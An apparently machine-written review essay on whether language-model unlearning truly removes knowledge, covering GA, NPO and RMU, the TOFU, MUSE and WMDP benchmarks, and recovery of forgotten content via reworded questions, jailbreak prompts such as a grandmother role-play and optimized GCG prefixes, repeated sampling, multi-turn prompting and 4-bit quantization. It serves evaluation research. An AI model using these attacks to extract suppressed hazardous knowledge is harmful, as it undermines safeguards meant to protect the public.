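# Is unlearning in language models shallow? Evidence from prompts, quantization and relearning

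## What unlearning claims to do, and what would count as removal

Machine unlearning means modifying a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training data. For a large language model, that data might be a novel, one person's biography or a collection of virology papers. The forget set is the data whose influence researchers want to remove, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge the model should keep. The original model is the model before unlearning. The standard of comparison is a retrained model, which is trained without the forget set.

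People ask for removal for several reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased. Many unlearning papers assume that this right covers trained models as well as datasets, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still open to debate. Authors have also sued AI companies over copyrighted text in training data, and developers worry that a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network.

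The most direct way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and train again. Developers can't simply delete it from the finished model, because nobody can look up a training example among the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. But retraining takes a lot of computation. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, report that pretraining Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while their own edit took about one. Developers may also have to retrain repeatedly as new deletion requests arrive. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, describe two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. The GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so a single retraining run can't cover both. A developer can plan ahead by splitting the training data into parts and saving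 copies of the model during training, so that a deletion requires repeating only some of the training. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, say such schemes offer verifiable guarantees, but they don't help with a model that has already gone through ordinary training.

### How the methods work

Most developers therefore edit the original model by fine-tuning it, that is, by training it further on a small dataset. The usual procedure adjusts the weights to minimize

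forget loss + α × retain loss.

A loss is a number that training reduces. The forget loss falls as the model's behavior on the forget set moves away from its original behavior, the retain loss is low while the model still does well on the retain set, and α sets the balance between the two. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) treat twelve recent methods as different versions of this formula in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. Three of these methods, or close variants, recur throughout the literature on whether unlearning lasts.

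Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and GA lowers that probability for text in the forget set. It minimizes the logarithm of the probability, which has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use a simple classifier to show that each step can keep changing the model by a constant amount even after the unwanted answer has become extremely unlikely. In their experiments the model soon produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Eldan and Russinovich also object that most words in a Harry Potter novel have little to do with Harry Potter, and that penalizing the model for completing "Hello. My name is" with "Harry" mainly damages its ability to handle introductions.

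Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a floor under the loss. It derives from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse ones, and forget-set answers fill that role. Write r for the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss is the average of

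(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. As r falls toward zero, so does the loss, and it can fall no further. Differentiating it gives a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). That factor equals 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the value that Lee and colleagues use, take an answer of twenty tokens, each of them now ten times less likely than before: the factor is about 0.02, and the answer hardly moves the weights any more. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the slide toward collapse is exponentially slower than with GA. They also obtained reasonable results when the forget set was half of the data, where earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

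Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text, instead of on its output probabilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU to disturb the activations on hazardous text while preserving them on harmless text. Its forget loss is the squared distance between the activations on hazardous text at a chosen layer and one fixed random vector, scaled by a constant. Its retain loss is the squared distance between the new activations on harmless text and the original model's. The later layers then receive noise in place of a usable representation of a hazardous question, and accuracy drops toward guessing. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, RMU distorts the activations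 for all the tokens that follow.

None of these losses measures whether the knowledge is gone. GA and NPO make particular wordings improbable, and RMU scrambles activations on particular topics. A slight adjustment to the model could do either while leaving the knowledge intact. The adjustments may be slight in practice, because developers combine a retain loss with very small training steps to protect the model's general abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that both keep the unlearned weights close to the original ones.

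### The four testbeds

Much of the evidence comes from one public model and three benchmarks.

The "Who's Harry Potter" model is a version of Llama-2-7B that Eldan and Russinovich trained to remove the content of the novels. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions specific to the books and give a generic substitute for each ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"). They then trained the model to continue the original passages roughly as it would have continued them with the substitutes in place. When asked who Harry Potter is, the trained model describes a British actor, writer and director.

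In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. They fine-tuned models on all the pairs, then set the task of forgetting 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors.

MUSE, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It checks for verbatim copying, correct answers to questions about the text, and statistical traces that the text was in the training data. It also covers the concerns of the company running the model, including whether the model stays generally useful and how well unlearning handles large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

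WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Its writers aimed at knowledge that borders on dangerous material and filtered out the most sensitive items. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25 percent. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an accuracy for Zephyr-7B on the biosecurity questions of 64.4 percent before RMU and 29.9 percent after.

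These testbeds date from 2023 and 2024 and are still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports results on TOFU, and *GROM* (2026) on MUSE. Fan and colleagues note that TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune the content into a model and then require its removal, whereas WMDP targets what a model learned in pretraining. With TOFU or MUSE, a researcher can produce a retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning the same starting model on the retain set alone. For WMDP and the "Who's Harry Potter" model, a true retrained model would require a new pretraining run. Qiu and colleagues consider that generally infeasible, especially for outside auditors, who cannot obtain the training data. However, Fan and colleagues found that fine-tuning the content into the models, as TOFU and MUSE do, had already reduced the models' general abilities before any unlearning began.

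### Removal and suppression

Information is removed when the weights no longer contain it, and suppressed when the weights still contain it but the model does not normally output it. Bogen and colleagues treat removal and suppression as separate goals, which call for different methods and may have different legal standing. A person's deletion request under the GDPR, for instance, might have nothing to do with what the model outputs. Removal also doesn't guarantee that the model won't output something similar, since these models generalize beyond their examples. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still end up with a model that draws something close to him.

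Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal a precise meaning. Their example is the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Now suppose that it had been 1949, that the training data had reflected this, and that the developer had trained and then unlearned the model in just the same way. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not be predictably different in the two cases. They may differ through the randomness of training, but nothing in them should depend on the year. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning procedure. The criterion is then

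I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the answer. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, it ranges from one bit, when the weights settle the question, down to zero, when they are no better than a coin toss.

Suppose unlearning has pushed a model away from the truth, so that it always picks 1949. It scores zero on the question, but anyone who knows how the developer treated it can infer the right answer, so by this definition nothing has been removed. Successful removal would leave the model scoring at chance, and a score well below chance is a sign that information remains.

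Deeb and Roger restrict the criterion to facts that are practically impossible to guess, because general knowledge narrows down the answers to many others. Nobody can calculate the quantity directly for a large model, since that would mean repeating the training many times under both answers. Researchers have to try to extract the information instead. An attack that recovers an answer it did not supply shows that the weights held that answer, but a failed attack does not show that the answer is gone, because a better attack might have succeeded.

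Researchers disagree, for example, about whether RMU does more than mask knowledge. Li and colleagues took it as evidence that RMU does more when linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct option from a model's activations, scored little better than random after unlearning. Deeb and Roger answer that probes are too weak to detect information in the weights, and that RMU models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce what it has been trained to withhold. Their reply seems right, because RMU scrambles activations, so a probe that reads them could fail even if the weights still encode the answer.

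Zero mutual information is also a slightly different standard from matching a retrained model. The founding year of the World Health Organization appears in many documents, so a model retrained without one encyclopedia article would still answer 1948. The retrained model is the right comparison for a request to delete that article, but it may be too lenient for hazardous knowledge, because the developer wants the capability gone whatever its source. TOFU largely avoids this problem because its invented authors appear nowhere else. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach, not that it be removed, but they add that resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to assess and that researchers have tended to overestimate it.

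### Three strengths of claim, and who can test them

A developer who reports successful unlearning may be claiming any of three things. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with the access needed to test each one.

| Claim | Test | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not produce the content in ordinary use | Direct questions, or passages to complete | Any user |
| It still does not when someone prompts it adversarially | Reworded questions and jailbreaks | Any user |
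| It still does not when someone compresses it | Quantization: storing the weights with fewer bits, which rounds them to a coarse grid | Anyone who deploys the model from its weights |
| It still does not when someone trains it further | Relearning: fine-tuning the unlearned model to see whether the content returns | Anyone with the weights and some computing power, or a customer whose provider offers fine-tuning |
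| Its weights hold no more of the content than a retrained model's | All of the above, on the unlearned and the retrained model alike | In practice the developer, who has the training data |

The three middle rows all concern robustness, each under a different kind of pressure, and since 2024 researchers have recovered forgotten content under all three. Which row matters depends on how people will access the model. Li and colleagues present unlearning chiefly as protection for models that a company keeps on its own servers. They exclude relearning from their threat model because, they argue, the company can always apply unlearning just before it serves the model. That limit is reasonable for a closed service, but it gives no assurance about a model whose weights anyone can download.

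Whatever the claim, an unlearned model's score is hard to interpret without other scores to compare it with. Maini and colleagues measured answers with ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference answer's words that a model reproduces in the same order. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before fine-tuning on the fictitious authors, presumably because questions and answers share names and phrasing, and 0.98 afterward. An unlearned model that scored 0.40 would be only about 6 percent of the way from 0.36 to 0.98, although the score alone might suggest that 40 percent of the content survives. Even 0.36 is probably too low a baseline, because a model retrained without the authors to be forgotten would still learn the style of the answers from the other authors.

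Unlearning can also go too far. MUSE measures how well an outsider can tell forget-set texts from similar texts that the model was never trained on, and expresses the result relative to the retrained model, which therefore scores 0. A large negative value means that unlearning did too little, while a large positive value means that it made the forget set abnormally improbable, which also reveals what was in the training data. On the news articles, *GROM* reports −3.80 for its own method and values above 100 for NPO and for gradient ascent with a retain loss.

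TOFU builds the comparison into its main score, forget quality, which is the p-value of a test comparing how strongly the unlearned and retrained models favor true answers over false ones. A value below 0.05 means that the test can tell the models apart. On the smallest forget set, with two authors and 40 questions, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05. This failure is telling because differences are hard to detect with so few questions. For the same reason, a pass would have been weak evidence of forgetting.

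WMDP has no such reference point. Scores are usually compared with the 25 percent that guessing yields, but a model that had never read the hazardous papers might do better by using ordinary biology to rule out options. Deeb and Roger also observe that some questions test skills instead of facts. How far above 25 percent such a model would score is unknown.

The comparison models have to go through the same treatment as the unlearned one, because quantization may also change the original model's score, and fine-tuning may raise the score of a model that never saw the forget set. Feng and colleagues stress the second possibility, because if the unlearned model learns something about the answers from the test, a rise in its score cannot show that it already had the knowledge.

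## Testing with reworded questions and jailbreak prompts

Anyone who can send text to a model can run a prompt test. The tester asks the unlearned model for the forgotten content in a form the unlearning procedure did not cover, and asks the original model and any retrained model the same questions.

### Eight tests of the "Who's Harry Potter" model

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, ran eight tests on the "Who's Harry Potter" model. Most of them use the Familiarity score, which Eldan and Russinovich devised for the same model. The model continues a short passage about the Potter world, and GPT-4 checks the continuation for references that were not in the passage. A detail unique to the books scores 1 point, one that only fits their themes scores 0.2, and anything else scores 0. The unlearned model averaged 0.09, which is 77 percent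 below the original model's average.

This score favors the method because it mostly counts the books' special vocabulary, which the model was trained to avoid. A model could remember the whole plot and still score near zero if it avoided the names.

Two results still favor the method. The unlearned model scored lower than the original on prompts that GPT-4 had translated into Spanish and Russian, although Llama-2 did so badly in both languages that the comparison is not very informative. When the researchers told the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, its score fell, but not as far as the unlearned model's.

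Other prompts brought some of the content back. Two jailbreaks modestly raised the unlearned model's Familiarity score. One told the model that it knew everything about the books, and the other asked for help on behalf of someone whose grandmother used to read them aloud. Adding the first lines of the first book or a summary of the series before the passage also raised the score. The researchers tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but the summaries name Hogwarts and Voldemort, so repeating those names doesn't show that the model remembered them.

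The researchers also fine-tuned both models on excerpts from the first three books. After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, the unlearned model scored nearly as high as the original had before this training, but still lower than the original after the same training. Training on 800 sentences raised its score less. Models can learn Potter vocabulary from the excerpts, so part of the rise is probably new learning.

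The trivia results are more damaging. GPT-4 wrote 1,239 questions about the books, and the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short answers. Most of the gap disappeared when the models only had to choose between two options. Probes trained on the activations identified the right option equally well in both models when the wrong option was implausible, and a little less well in the unlearned model when the wrong option was plausible. However, Lynch and colleagues did not compare against a model never trained on the books, and such a model could also reject many implausible options.

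In the last test, a test for side effects, the model's familiarity with four of five neighboring subjects fell, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. The edit therefore affected more than the novels, even though the model could still say much of what it could before about the novels themselves.

### Rewording and reformatting

Some unlearning failures appear without a jailbreak. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used only ordinary English questions on the benchmark's own topic. On TOFU, they joined a question about an author to be forgotten with one about an author to be kept. A retrained model makes up an answer to the first and gets the second right, but the unlearned models tended to treat both questions alike. A model trained to decline forget-set questions often declined both, as did ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect such questions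 and then corrupts the prompt. In one example, though, ECO answered both correctly. The model unlearned with gradient ascent gave stable answers about retained authors, though they were worse to begin with.

The same researchers then took harmless questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP forget set. The original model generally scored higher on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out, but the RMU model's accuracy fell 28 percentage points, close to the level of guessing. Both experiments suggest that models trained with these methods detect a topic and react to it, which is a sign of suppression.

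A benchmark may not distinguish a model that has lost knowledge from one whose answers are filtered. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that refuses whenever the question or answer contains the name of an author the model is supposed to forget. It blocked at least 99.7 percent of TOFU's forget-set questions and no others, without changing the model's weights.

Wording also matters in the model's answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, describe a model trained with NPO to forget which language an invented author writes in. Its original answer was a long sentence saying that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After the training, it answered "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, so by both measures the model had forgotten. Their explanation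 is that probabilities must add up to one, so when NPO makes one wording less likely, others become more likely, mostly those that were already likely, and these often mean the same thing. English is also an obvious guess, so the example is stronger evidence that the scores are unreliable measures of forgetting than that the model still remembers the fact.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports the largest accuracy gains in this literature, up to 1750 percent. It tests RMU and LLMU, a gradient-ascent method, by translating questions, removing technical terms, rewriting questions as poems, or placing five solved questions on another subject before them. The 1750 percent gain comes from a Llama-3-8B model whose accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose from 1.0 to 17.8 percent after the questions were translated into Farsi. That is still below the 25 percent expected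 from guessing and the original model's 46.6 percent.

A score of 1 percent means that the model answered hardly any questions. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on just the questions it did answer, which was 51.4 percent before translation and 46.8 percent after. Dividing overall accuracy by this figure gives the share of questions answered, which rose from about 2 to 38 percent. Translation made the model answer far more often, and its answers were about as good as the original model's.

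The biosecurity results are easier to interpret. The LLMU version of the same model rose from 3.0 to 37.4 percent when the questions were in Hindi, compared with 71.0 percent for the original. RMU on Zephyr-7B reached only 29.3 percent. Each of these figures is the highest score from many rewordings, which biases it upward, so the RMU result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

### Asking the same question many times

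Most benchmarks score a single answer generated by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. Deployed chatbots usually sample instead, drawing each token at random according to its probability. If unlearning moves the right name from most probable to second most probable, greedy decoding will never output it, but sampling regularly will. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found that methods which looked successful under greedy decoding leaked supposedly unlearned information under sampling.

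If one sample reveals the answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent samples does is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the probability p that a single sample reveals the answer is 1 percent, 128 samples have a 72 percent chance of including at least one leak. Scholten and colleagues therefore propose that testers report an upper bound on p. If a tester draws n samples and sees no leak, the bound at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 128 clean samples it is 2.3 percent, so the model might still reveal the answer as often as once in about 43 attempts.

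In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) applied repeated sampling to several benchmarks. On TOFU, they drew 200 answers per question from a Llama model with 1 billion weights and had another language model judge whether each answer implied the true one. The table gives the estimated share of questions for which at least one sampled answer implied the true one.

| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
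|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| RULE, their own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The retrained model never saw these authors, yet it still gives the correct answer 62 percent of the time, because a model can guess many professions, languages and genres in 128 tries. NPO's figure of 0.745 therefore does not mean that unlearning failed almost completely. Measured from the retrained model toward the original, NPO is about 31 percent of the way with one sample and 47 percent with 128. Repeated sampling does reveal more, but much less than one would conclude from the raw numbers.

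Reisizadeh and colleagues present RULE's near-zero scores as a success, which they are if the only goal is to keep the answers from appearing. But they are too low when judged against the retrained model, because a model must retain some trace of the correct answers to avoid them this consistently.

Repeated sampling works poorly for multiple-choice tests. On a four-option question, a model guessing at random has a 99 percent chance of picking the right option at least once in 16 tries.

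### Conversations and combinations of jailbreaks

Two studies from 2026 extend prompt testing to conversations and to sets of attacks. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, had a model answer a WMDP biosecurity question and then let it answer again. In one version they told it when it was wrong, in another they also blocked its first answer, and in a third they only asked it to reconsider.

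Telling a model that its answer to a four-option question was wrong rules out one option. A model that guesses gets 25 percent right at first and a third of the other 75 percent on the second try, so its expected score rises to 50 percent. Asking a model to reconsider doesn't reveal whether its first answer was right, yet it raised the scores of the Llama-3-8B models unlearned with GA or NPO from about 25 percent to between 41 and 53 percent. The original model's score fell from 67 to 66 percent, and the RMU model's stayed at 27 percent. The effect was weaker on Zephyr-7B, where the highest-scoring unlearned model reached 37 percent.

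Even unrelated conversation raised scores a little. After a series of sociology questions, one version of Llama unlearned with NPO rose from 26 to 33 percent on biosecurity, although those questions could not have taught it the answers.

However, unlearning had badly damaged these GA and NPO models well beyond biosecurity. The Llama versions scored between 25 and 30 percent on MMLU, little better than guessing, while the original scored 57 percent. The second round may have repaired some of that general damage. The experiment is good evidence that the knowledge had survived in these models, but the same methods might give different results if applied more carefully.

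The RMU model kept its MMLU score at 55 percent, but when told that its answer was wrong, it changed the answer in only 18 percent of cases, while the original model almost always did. After a conversation that touched on the forget set, the RMU model's MMLU score dropped to 23 percent.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, ran three jailbreaks on every model and kept the best result. They also wrote 100 safe questions per domain on subjects close to the forget set. These are their biosecurity results for Llama-3-8B, in percent correct.

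| Method | Direct questions | Best of three jailbreaks | Safe neighboring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 69 | not reported | 100 |
| RMU | 25 | 28 | 26 |
| ELM | 33 | 49 | 48 |
| NPO | 29 | 54 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 38 |

These methods perform about the same on direct questions but very differently under the jailbreaks. RMU withstood all three jailbreaks, but on this model it had also removed the neighboring knowledge, and scores there were no better than guessing. On Zephyr-7B, RMU kept more of the neighboring knowledge, scoring 47 percent compared with the original model's 98, and the best jailbreak raised its score on the unlearned knowledge from 32 to 36 percent.

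Nearly all the recovery in the table comes from one attack, an enhanced version of GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which needs the model's weights to compute its prompt. The other two attacks use only conversation and left OrthoGrad at 25 percent. But on Zephyr-7B, a conversation that escalated step by step raised ELM from 27 to 54 percent. Still, for most of these models, a user without the weights would have recovered little.

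Diamant and colleagues dropped a fourth attack, in which a second language model writes the prompts, because those prompts kept hinting at the answers. A correct response to such a prompt doesn't show that the model remembered the answer. A reader can notice a hint in plain English, but the token strings found by GCG are usually unreadable, so it is harder to tell whether they also hint at the answer.

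### Whether optimized prompts supply the answers

Enhanced GCG searches for a question prefix of about 100 tokens that makes correct answers more likely. It also favors prefixes that bring the unlearned model's activations closer to the original model's. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, a prefix tuned on fewer than ten questions raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions to nearly 55 percent.

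Feng and colleagues object that the prefix may have encoded the answers. Each token is one of about 32,000 and so holds about 15 bits, which means 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits. Each answer is one of four and takes 2 bits. Getting 55 percent of about 1,300 questions right would take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or about 1,430 bits, which just fits in the prefix.

The calculation gives an upper limit on how much information the prefix could hold, but doesn't explain how the answers would have got into it. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose correct options amount to less than 20 bits. The original model's activations may have provided more information, but only about those same questions. The search had no access to the answers to the other 1,290 or so.

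The estimate of 1,430 bits is too high, since random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. In theory, about 380 bits are enough to raise accuracy from 25 to 55 percent. That makes the answers easier to fit into a prefix, but it doesn't explain where they would come from.

If the prefix did not supply the answers, the model got them from its weights or from the questions. The questions are a plausible source because the prefix could induce a rule of thumb, such as preferring the most detailed option, that works even on questions the prefix was never tuned on. The prefix could also restore a general skill in reasoning about biology that has little to do with the forgotten papers.

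To support their objection, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biosecurity test until it had memorized the answers, then used seven questions to tune a prefix on that model. Putting the prefix before the test questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They conclude that a prefix can inject knowledge, but seven questions are again too few to convey the rest of the answers, and the ordinary model may have become better at using what it knew. The result does show that a prefix can raise the score of a model that has not been through unlearning, so a higher score alone does not measure how much unlearning an attack has undone. A cleaner control would tune a prefix in the same way for a model that never saw the facts, which is possible with TOFU because its facts are about invented authors.

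Their point about answer format is stronger. With the prefix, the unlearned model scored 53.9 percent when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3 percent when they judged its open-ended answers. This difference matters a lot for misuse, because an attacker needs the model to explain something and rarely has four options to offer it. It matters less for whether the knowledge was removed. If the model picks the right letter on questions that weren't used in the search, and does so more often than cues in the wording would allow, the weights still hold something about the answer.

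The answer format can also reverse a comparison between methods. In another test, Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest string that would make the model give each correct answer. When the models answered by choosing a letter, the RMU and NPO models were only slightly harder to break than the original model. When they had to write out the answer, the RMU model was harder to break than the original on biosecurity and cybersecurity, while the NPO model tended to be easier.

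### What a fail and a pass establish

If a model produces content it was supposed to forget, its weights still hold that content, provided that the prompt did not supply it and a model trained without the forget set would produce it less often. Testers most often leave the second condition unchecked. On TOFU, they can check it directly against a retrained model. Without one, they have to rely on questions whose answers are hard to guess and on prompts with no relevant content, such as a bare request to reconsider. When both conditions hold, even a modest difference between the two models' rates refutes a claim that the content was removed. Whether it also refutes a claim about ordinary use depends on how unusual the prompt was.

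Passing these tests establishes much less than failing them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* points out that they only give a lower bound on the worst that a model can output. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn's statistical guarantee covers repeated samples from one prompt, and nobody can draw a representative sample of the prompts an attacker might invent. A model can also pass because it has stopped answering properly, so a pass means little unless the model still scores normally on neighboring subjects.

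## Testing with quantization

Quantization is a cleaner test than most prompts because a prompt may hint at the answer, while rounding a weight can only discard information. If a forgotten passage reappears after rounding, the weights already held it. The one exception is when a quantization method uses sample text to decide how to round, so a tester has to make sure that this text includes nothing from the forget set.

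Quantization is also a routine step in deployment. Developers typically store each weight with 16 bits, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits it needs about 3.5 gigabytes, which many laptops can hold. Someone who downloads an unlearned model may quantize it for convenience and undo the unlearning by accident. The test requires no further training or special prompts. The tester loads the unlearned, original and retrained models at lower precision and repeats the earlier measurements on each.

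### Recovery at 4 bits

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues applied this test to six methods on both parts of MUSE, the news articles and the Harry Potter books. The methods were GA and NPO, each alone and with either of two retain losses. One is ordinary training on the retain set. The other, a KL constraint, penalizes the model when its predictions on the retain set drift from the original model's. MUSE's verbatim score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real one, and its knowledge score measures how closely the model's answers to questions match the correct ones. Both run from 0 to 100.

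"Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization" reports that the four methods with a retain loss left an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to remove at full precision, and 83 percent at 4 bits. The scores at 8 bits were nearly the same as at full precision.

On the news articles, AWQ and GPTQ, which use general sample text to reduce rounding errors, gave nearly the same results as simple rounding to the nearest value. GA with the KL constraint had a verbatim score of 14.1 at full precision. At 4 bits it scored 33.8 with simple rounding, 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ. The original model, also at 4 bits with simple rounding, scored 34.2.

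Quantization also reversed the side effects of unlearning. The same method had lowered the score on questions about the retained news articles from 55.2 to 23.1. At 4 bits that score rose to 45.8, close to the original model's 48.2 at 4 bits, so a developer who checked only general usefulness would have seen an improvement.

### What the percentages measure

The verbatim scores for GA with the KL constraint on the books show how much depends on the comparison.

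| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a rise from 13 to 89 percent. They get the first figure by dividing 13.0 by 99.8, the full-precision original's score, and the second by dividing 75.6 by 85.3, the quantized original's score. Dividing both by 99.8 gives a rise from 13 to 76 percent.

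Neither version allows for what a model can score without having seen the books. After subtracting the retrained model's score, the unlearned model at 4 bits is

(75.6 − 13.6) / (85.3 − 13.6) = 86 percent

of the way from the retrained to the original model. With the full-precision scores as both reference points, the figure is 72 percent. Before quantization it was slightly below zero. Most of the memorized text came back on any of these measures.

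The choice of baseline matters much more for the knowledge questions. Quantization raised the same unlearned model's score on them from 15.1 to 34.6, while lowering the original's from 59.4 to 36.8 and the retrained model's from 28.9 to 24.1. Recovery is 83 percent when measured between the quantized retrained and original models, but only 19 percent between their full-precision versions. Quantization erased most of the effect of unlearning, but it also removed more than half of the original model's advantage over the retrained one. The 83 percent figure is the right one for judging whether the unlearning survived, and the 19 percent figure for judging how much of the original's knowledge a user can now get.

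The averages need the same correction. If every memorization score is divided by the original model's, the retrained models average about 38 percent at full precision and 50 percent at 4 bits, although they never saw the forget set. The reported 83 percent should therefore be compared with about 50 percent, not zero, and it is still well above that. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give 13 and 54 percent for the news articles. Their baseline scores are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so their percentages reflect a different calculation, not a replication. The percentages match the verbatim scores divided by the full-precision original's.

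### Why rounding restores the content

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the coarseness of the grid. Quantization to N bits replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

Here max|w| is the largest absolute value in the block of weights that share a grid, and Δ is the distance between grid points. In their example the largest weight is 200, so Δ is 25 at 4 bits and 1.5625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 4. At 4 bits both values round to 0, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 3.125 and 4.6875, so the change remains. The methods they tested mostly make small changes like this one, so at 4 bits the unlearned model becomes almost the same as the quantized original.

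The paper says that a change must exceed 12.5 to have any effect at 4 bits, but this holds only for a weight in the middle of its interval. A weight that moves from 12.4 to 12.6 rounds to 25 instead of 0. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of 0.1 alters the rounded value of about one weight in 250 at 4 bits and one in 16 at 8 bits. Each of those weights moves by a full step, so rounding erases most of a small update and exaggerates the few changes that remain.

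*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared the quantized weights of a Llama-2-7B model before and after unlearning with gradient ascent and training on the retain set. Unlearning had changed the weights by an average of 0.00003, while the gap between adjacent 4-bit values was about 0.268. Between 99.94 and 100 percent of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. *QUAIL* calculated the gap from the range of weights across the whole model, but quantizers that give each small block of weights its own grid usually have smaller gaps.

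At 8 bits, about 99 percent of the weights also matched, but the forgetting persisted in Zhang and colleagues' tests. High overlap alone therefore doesn't predict recovery. In a model with 7 billion weights, the remaining 1 percent is 70 million weights, apparently enough to keep the content suppressed.

Wang and colleagues offer another explanation. They plotted the forget loss around an unlearned model and found that it changes steeply with small changes in the weights, while the retain loss is flatter. Rounding errors might therefore push the model out of the small region where the content stays suppressed. This could contribute, but the scores fit the first explanation better, because random damage alone would be unlikely to bring performance on the retain set back to the quantized original's level.

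### Models that did not recover

GA without a retain loss scored 0 for memorization at every precision, but it also scored 0 on the retain set. The model no longer worked in general, so its failure to reproduce the forget set is not evidence that the information was removed.

Quantization can partly restore a model that unlearning has ruined. On the news questions, NPO without a retain loss scored 0 on both the forget and retain sets at full precision, but 25.4 and 27.9 respectively at 4 bits. On the books, RMU rose from 0 on both sets to 29.3 on the forget set and 41.8 on the retain set. These increases show that the earlier zeros did not mean the knowledge had been removed, but they are little evidence of how a working RMU model would respond to quantization.

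Quantization restores little in other models because they had forgotten little. Zhang and colleagues also used RWKU, a benchmark about real famous people, to test a model trained to answer that it did not know. On fill-in-the-blank questions, it still scored 76.6 at full precision, compared with 85.9 for the original model, and quantization lowered its score to 66.6. This drop probably reflects general damage from rounding rather than forgetting. On ordinary questions, where the training had worked, quantization raised the score from 25.7 to 47.3.

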